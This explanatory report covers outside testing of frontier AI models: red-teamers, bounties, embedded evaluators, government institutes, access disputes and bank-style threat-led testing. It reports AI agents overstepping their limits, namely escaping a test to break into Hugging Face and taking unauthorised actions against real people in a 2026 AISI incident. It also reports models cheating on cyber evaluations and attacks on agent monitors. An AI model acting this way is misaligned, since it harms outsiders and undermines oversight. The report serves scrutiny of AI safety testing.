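Developers turn some of the testers' findings into repeatable tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 got past the safeguards against sexually explicit images and found gaps concerning misinformation and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or adequately rewrote each prompt that broke the rules. Testers also discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to test whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage for another model to recover.

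Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that human testing is slow and expensive, that a jailbreak testers discover could leak to criminals, and that testers with research or business interests get a head start on competitors without early access. That advantage probably makes some testers reluctant to annoy the company that provides it.

OpenAI chooses and pays these experts, much as it would consultants, and controls most of what they can publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, the company said that red-teamers' pre-release results fell under non-disclosure agreements or needed its approval. It also had the final say on system cards.

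### Firms, bounties and gifts

Developers also bring in specialist organisations, which use their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI had such organisations assess the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and hack. The developer still sets the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can stop a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but details of a failed safeguard could easily count as confidential.

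METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and some people later said it had audited them. METR has tried to correct the impression that early access amounts to an audit, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release.

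An outside group can at least refuse to endorse a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the group's tests for deception and sabotage, includes one model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which the group declined to give a formal assessment.

A bug bounty is open to more people, but the developer still decides who may enter, what they attack and what counts as success. OpenAI limited its 2025 bounty for GPT-5's biology safeguards to invited specialists and approved applicants. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of the company's test questions, and a non-disclosure agreement covered participants' prompts and findings. Bounties normally pay only for success, so a participant who finds nothing has little reason to write up what they tried. A bounty is therefore a good way to find weaknesses, but its results are poor evidence that none remain,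 as with Anthropic's bounty for the Fable 5 safeguards.

Microsoft gives outsiders more freedom but less access. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Its AI Red Team has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, without asking for particular results or work on Microsoft's products. Some study how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others how AI can help defenders. The alliance also includes a network of specialists who can join red-teaming when Microsoft's staff lack a language, a technical skill or knowledge of a region.

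The gifts suit research on neglected problems. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian university IIT Madras, says in the announcement that such partnerships draw attention to local risks in places with few resources. But Microsoft chooses the recipients, and a laboratory that hopes for another gift has some reason to soften its criticism. The announcement doesn't give the size of the gifts, promise access to unreleased models, or say whether the specialists in the network may publish their findings.

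### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers of a finished model can't see what happened during its training or how the company's staff use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, makes this its main argument and recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The idea had become urgent two months earlier, when agents running on OpenAI's models left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let evaluators in.

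Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design, or architecture, of the models. Anthropic staff may talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

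Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.

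On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. The terms differ considerably, as thezvi details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
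|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to a risk assessor's, with three exceptions | No veto, narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months, agreed models and questions, approved staff | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Agreed access to that run, within which METR sets its priorities | Independent, with possible redactions |
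| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks, selected models, documents and researchers | Nothing on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a detailed definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some findings public |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though its approval rule for evaluators at the lowest level amounts to a veto. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies can require redactions. Anthropic's redactions must fall into categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal weakens its report. Under the terms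 it announced, OpenAI can also request delays, while the accounts of Anthropic's terms mention no such right.

The interview terms could matter more than any of these. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. The public might therefore learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, even if an engineer had given Apollo a detailed warning.

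OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may approach, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where evaluators might learn what worries staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on its list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

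OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". thezvi agrees, though he welcomes the work and approves of the four organisations. He objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may partly fill that gap by examining how test results affect release decisions. GovAI wanted continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to this than a six-week pilot, but it covers only one evaluator, which Anthropic chose.

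### Secrecy and independence

The companies have serious reasons for wanting some control. An evaluator who moves between developers could take valuable secrets to a competitor, and some details of a model's weaknesses would help criminals. According to Reuters, the two companies discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones.

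Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. To protect secrets, METR refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename and lets only the people testing a model see its answers (METR, 2026). The six evaluators at Anthropic can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

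Precautions like these protect secrets without changing an evaluator's conclusions. They also make OpenAI's list of approved employees harder to justify, since Apollo's staff could accept the same confidentiality rules and talk to any employee. Redactions are easier to defend, but the details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

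The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a host can influence a report without a veto. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, for two days, but the work grew to six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers edited the structure, emphasis and tone after its comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement in writing and redacting the report, which no contract term would have prevented.

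Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI fired three people that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If that is true, the firings, whatever the reason for them, may limit what evaluators learn as much as the list of approved employees does.

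METR depends on developers more for access than for money. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, only access to models and free use of them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Of the 15 published evaluations it lists, 12 were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test a closed model on its own after release, but it needs the developer's consent to test one beforehand or to see how the company uses it.

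Other evaluators may have closer financial ties. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Public funding could reduce such ties, but it wouldn't make companies give evaluators access.

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set out minimum conditions for external testing: broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. Companies could meet all of these conditions and still choose who tests their systems. Testers who want to be invited back have a reason to go easy on a company, even if nobody asks them to.

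Still, testers invited by developers have produced findings against the developers' interests. In March 2026, METR published the results of a staff member's three weeks of attacks on the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which someone with only a public account could hardly have looked for. While reviewing one Anthropic risk report, METR also read five passages that the company had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

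Findings like these are credible because the developer would have preferred not to see them. A favourable report is harder to judge because its value depends on which records the evaluators saw, whom they met and what they had to leave out. Evaluators should publish those limits alongside their conclusions.

### Researchers nobody invited

Anyone with an account can attack a public chatbot, and an uninvited researcher doesn't have to please the developer. But the usage policy may forbid the requests that a safety test requires. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in the worst case, sue.

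In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily give such researchers a legal and technical "safe harbor". Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that followed the developers' rules for disclosing flaws. To stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers, the group suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for people and giving anyone who lost an account a way to appeal.

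The technical promise not to ban researchers' accounts is hard to keep because researchers and criminals can type the same text, and banning suspicious accounts is one of the developer's safeguards. If saying "I'm a researcher" were enough to avoid a ban, criminals would say it too. Having a university vouch for people in advance largely solves this, but it leaves out independent hackers, who find many of the jailbreaks.

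*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, calls for three changes to what happens after someone finds a flaw: a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect the people who use them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this.

Company terms have changed less. Usage policies still often leave good-faith researchers unprotected. Most reporting systems also don't allow anonymous reports, so researchers may have to give their name while describing conduct that the developer's policy prohibits.

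## Government testing of frontier models and the terms of access

Government testers work with the developer's permission, so they can report a flaw without admitting that they broke its usage policy. They can also draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, both test models before release. Neither can force a developer to take part, so every pre-release test of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) starts with an agreement.

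### From agreement to publication

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the first American testing agreements in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing on classified systems and let staff from other agencies take part. McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, describes a similar agreement between Microsoft and AISI that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how AI systems behave in sensitive conversations.

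The developer then provides access, and the testers want much more than a customer gets. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asks for both the version of each model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, and anyone who jailbreaks it later can use that ability. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk to the engineers who know it best. It asks developers not to log its tests, since a company that saw the questions could prepare later models for them.

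Anthropic and OpenAI had granted much of this access by September 2025. Anthropic gave testers unprotected models, early versions of its classifiers, detailed lists of forbidden requests, and live classifier scores that showed how close an attack had come to working (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). OpenAI let the British testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor its products, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Criminals don't have these advantages, so most real attackers may be unable to carry out an attack that succeeds under such conditions. If an attack fails even with this access, that is much better evidence for the safeguards than a failed bounty submission.

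AISI designs its tests before it gets the model. Staff write down the method, scoring, comparisons with people or other models, and the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and senior researchers and outside advisers review the plan in advance. The institute calls this preregistration, a scientific term for fixing the analysis before seeing the data. It does this mainly because a release date may be only weeks away, which leaves little time to check the work.

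In 2024, AISI was piloting tests in three tiers. The first tier was automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these showed a worrying jump in ability, people spent another week or two in the second tier trying to get more out of the model. The third tier added full red-teaming by experts, and sometimes studies comparing how well people did a task with and without the model's help. It could take several weeks. AISI admitted that it didn't know how often the quick tests missed something the slower ones would find, and if the first tier missed something, the later tests wouldn't be run.

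The expert red-teamers either follow the steps of a particular crime and see where the model helps, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. They usually test each scenario only once, so they can easily miss rare failures.

Testers report to the developer in private. In July 2025, CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two software vulnerabilities that it first thought an attacker couldn't use. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Sinha and colleagues expect separate AI and software teams to miss this kind of failure.

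The British work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted longer. From May 2025 the two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. This account comes from OpenAI, which says the institute agrees that the safeguards became substantially stronger. After government testers found a universal jailbreak at Anthropic, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

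The public learns less about this work, and learns it later. OpenAI described it in September 2025, after launching both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institutes publish some evaluations themselves, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists developers, national security partners and foreign governments among those who use AISI's findings. Publishing an evaluation does not mean approving the model. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

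### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, one of the fullest public reports of that year, describes two kinds of test.

In the first, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The institute sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty. At the top level, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. Each figure for the two harder levels is an average of five runs, in which the model could use up to 50 million tokens (word fragments that it reads or writes).

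Each capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many, so the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

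The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that lead to the equipment, so the result doesn't show whether it could have attacked the equipment.

The simulated company was also an easy target because it had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

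Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, since a result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but completing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence of progress.

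For a government worried about attacks, though, the exact success rate matters less than the model's ability to succeed at all. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries five times on an undefended network has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Mythos Preview's performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably do better.

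### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, whose maintainer refused it. The institute has found no harm to anyone.

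Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later runs built on what an earlier one had left online. The setting was also unusual, because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

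The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they didn't break out of a sealed environment. It hadn't expected them to use that access against strangers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

Human penetration testers work under rules of engagement, but the institute had not told these agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. It had some warning that this was optimistic. AISI (2026), an index of the institute's work, includes an April entry about an agent that worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity from inside a test environment. An entry from 21 July reports that models had cheated in all of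 the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July and lasted about three days. General security monitoring raised the alert, since the evaluation itself was not monitored. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it will check that each task has a permitted solution. Staff must also justify any internet access. All of its other evaluations already had detailed network controls. The institute planned an independent review by METR, and by October it had published an update on its security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

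Removing internet access would make the tests safer but less realistic, because a real attacker's model could look things up and fetch tools. A better design would let an agent reach approved sites but not post on them. Even that needs constant checking, since the developers have had similar failures. In a review, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

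Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the test found, and it has since added a test with a faulty task that has no permitted solution. An institute that asks for models without their safeguards will sometimes see behaviour like this, so it needs stronger containment than a company that uses the public version. A government planning to host such tests should have that containment in place before it receives the first model.

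### Voluntary terms in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the federal government a larger role in testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the government can help choose.

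Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement. Writers at Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argue that the president could not have created one by order alone, and that the courts would have blocked a requirement without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

Companies may have less choice in practice than the text implies. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump. If the terms remain secret, outsiders can't tell what a company gives up by joining or risks by refusing.

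The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers what companies do themselves: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, outside audits, and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the June order, under which the government itself would examine models. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

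On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up their own safety teams and engage outside auditors by the end of December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the same day (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

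A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The audit does not have to include attacks on a model. Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors may face the same pressures as other evaluators that developers choose. The accord would be stronger if it also specified what the auditor must be able to see and publish.

### Compulsory terms in the European Union

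The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that may pose "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but nobody could enforce it for the first year.

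That changed on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask for the model's withdrawal from the market. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and refusing access is grounds for a fine. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

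The Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the developer and to use its formal powers if those fail. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't require the Office to approve a model before release, so its evaluators may first see a model when customers do.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers testing before release, is voluntary. Developers can sign it and use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code expects evaluators to have adequate access, information and time, but it leaves much of the judgement about what is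 adequate to the developer. A company could therefore keep its promise while giving evaluators far less access than AISI considers necessary.

The second exception could become a loophole. Few organisations can evaluate a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a developer could set demanding conditions and then report that no evaluator met them. The AI Office can check for this by asking for records of the developer's search for evaluators.

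### The access disputes of 2026

Europe had no access to Anthropic's strongest models when the first dispute of 2026 began. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Eleven days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the order arrived on 12 June without specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The ban would also have covered the British institute's foreign staff, who were testing these models with Anthropic's permission.

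*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to its clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It suggests that developers may need to check their users' nationality, which few consumer services do. The government could not lawfully create a licence for AI models by executive order, but it was able to stop a release with its older export control powers.

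On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore selected organisations' access to Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the restricted release as a response to government pressure. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

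The British institute evidently had access again by late July, because it ran Mythos 5 in the tests that led to the incident. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had tested it.

The newspaper attributed much of this story to unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and following the Trump administration's lead. The government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the exclusion. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only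 last week". Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time.

Two possible reasons fit the timing, though neither is confirmed. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which would exclude a British body. This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations and the institute had still tested it. Ticong also notes that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, which happened on the institute's own systems.

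Commentators disagreed about how much the exclusion mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expected more such exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and thought the British institute had more capacity than CAISI. TNW suggested waiting for Anthropic's next frontier model to see whether the exclusion was a policy or a one-off decision.

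ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in the same week as the Financial Times story, after months of talks. More than three months had passed since the Commission confirmed its agreement, and Anthropic had already replaced the model. Bloomberg reported that ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

The British institute tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. The institute's December report on monitoring AI systems includes results from a pre-release version. If the Financial Times was right about the exclusion, it lasted for one model. Neither the institute nor the company has published an explanation of why access stopped or why it resumed.

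### Whether governments should compel access

Britain had no remedy in September. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

Voluntary cooperation has nevertheless produced the most useful tests so far. A regulator can order a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it can hardly order engineers to hold a frank weekly meeting about the weak points of their safeguards. A developer under threat of a fine would probably send lawyers to those meetings, which would make them less frank. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations as voluntary and credits much of their results to the detailed access the companies gave.

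The institutes can always test models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot refuse. In cyber tests, AISI found that two such models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute could therefore learn what the frontier could do about half a year earlier without any developer's cooperation. It could also buy access to a new closed model on release day, but that would be too late for the developer to change the safeguards before customers use them.

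Legal requirements to provide access also have a limit, because a country can normally regulate only what companies offer there. If Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, a British or European law may not apply to it. The EU's AI Office might get around this by asking to evaluate the underlying model, because Mythos 5.1 shares it with Fable 5.1, which is generally available. However, Anthropic might dispute whether it must supply a version with the safeguards removed.

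A law could require developers to give a public institute access to a model before release without requiring the model to pass a test. The institute could have a fixed number of working days with the model, both with and without its safeguards, and report privately first. The developer would still decide whether to release it. This would suit the current state of testing, which can't yet certify safety, and a company couldn't drop the testers for one model without explaining itself to a regulator. The institute would depend on the company's goodwill for time with its engineers, and it would have to show that it could keep a model without safeguards off the open internet.

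## Threat-led testing of European banks as a model for a region

European law already puts a duty of this kind on large banks. At least every three years, they must let hired testers attack the systems they use to serve customers, though they are not required to withstand the attack. The tests follow TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework from the European Central Bank (ECB). Threat intelligence is information about who is likely to attack an organisation, and how. The testers imitate those attackers, so they target employees and procedures as well as computers.

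### From CBEST to a legal duty

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marks the tenth anniversary of CBEST, which tests firms whose failure would damage the wider financial system. The ECB and the EU's national central banks followed in May 2018 with a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which countries could choose whether to adopt. According to the current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a common framework was needed because national authorities might otherwise create incompatible tests, and a bank working in several countries would have to go through each of them.

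The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, adopted in December 2022, made testing compulsory from 17 January 2025. It also required regulators to write the detailed rules in line with TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains those rules and bases several of its numbers, including the minimum length of an attack, on experience with TIBER-EU.

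The duty to test covers systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest insurers and trading venues, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm if a test isn't justified, or add others, such as crypto companies.

### Who takes part

Inside the tested firm, only top management and the small control team that manages the test know about it. The people who defend the firm, from security analysts to the help desk, are called the blue team and find out only when the attack is over. Everybody involved uses a code name for the test, because staff who knew about it would be more alert than usual. At least one member of the control team must be near the top of the firm's chain for reporting security incidents, so that this person can stop the defenders if they notice the attack and want to call the police.

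The firm hires a threat-intelligence provider to study the firm and its likely attackers, and red-team testers to carry out the attack. The authority appoints a test manager and at least one deputy. The test manager approves the main documents and checks that the firm follows the rules, but doesn't run the test. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to choose someone who isn't supervising the same firm at the time. Firms are probably more candid with an official who doesn't also supervise them.

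### A test from start to finish

A hypothetical Dutch payment company handles €200 billion a year and has customers in Spain and Portugal. Its test starts when the authority notifies it in writing.

| Phase | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The company forms its control team, sets the scope and hires the providers | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | The provider researches the company and proposes attacks | About 4 to 6 weeks |
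| Attack plan | The testers turn the proposals into a plan | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | The testers attack live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and joint exercises | Testers and defenders compare what they did | Up to 10 weeks |
| Closing documents | The company writes a summary and a repair plan | Up to 8 weeks |

If the company uses all the time allowed and the attack lasts only 12 weeks, the test takes about 15 months, not counting the time the authority needs to check the reports.

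During preparation, the company lists the functions it couldn't do without, such as paying shops, and the systems behind them. For each system, the control team sets at least one "flag", a goal that the testers try to reach. For the payment system, the flag might be changing the account number on an outgoing payment. The company's board has to approve the scope.

The threat-intelligence provider then looks for information a criminal could find, such as leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the company's own, and what employees post about their work. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack. The control team chooses at least three scenarios, which together must include an attack that interrupts a service, one that alters data and one that steals it. At most one scenario may be based on something other than known threats, such as a kind of attack that experts expect but haven't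 yet seen.

In the attack phase, a tester might telephone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a password, and use the replacement to log in and move towards the payment system. Real criminals can spend months on this and ignore the law. To compensate, the control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, but must record it. The control team shouldn't hand over the flag itself or switch off security controls. Testers may not bribe or threaten employees, or deliberately interrupt a critical service. The control team can stop the test at any time.

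If an employee catches the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret, and the test manager must approve it. As a last resort, testers and defenders can finish the test together in the open. The company can repair a critical weakness before the test ends.

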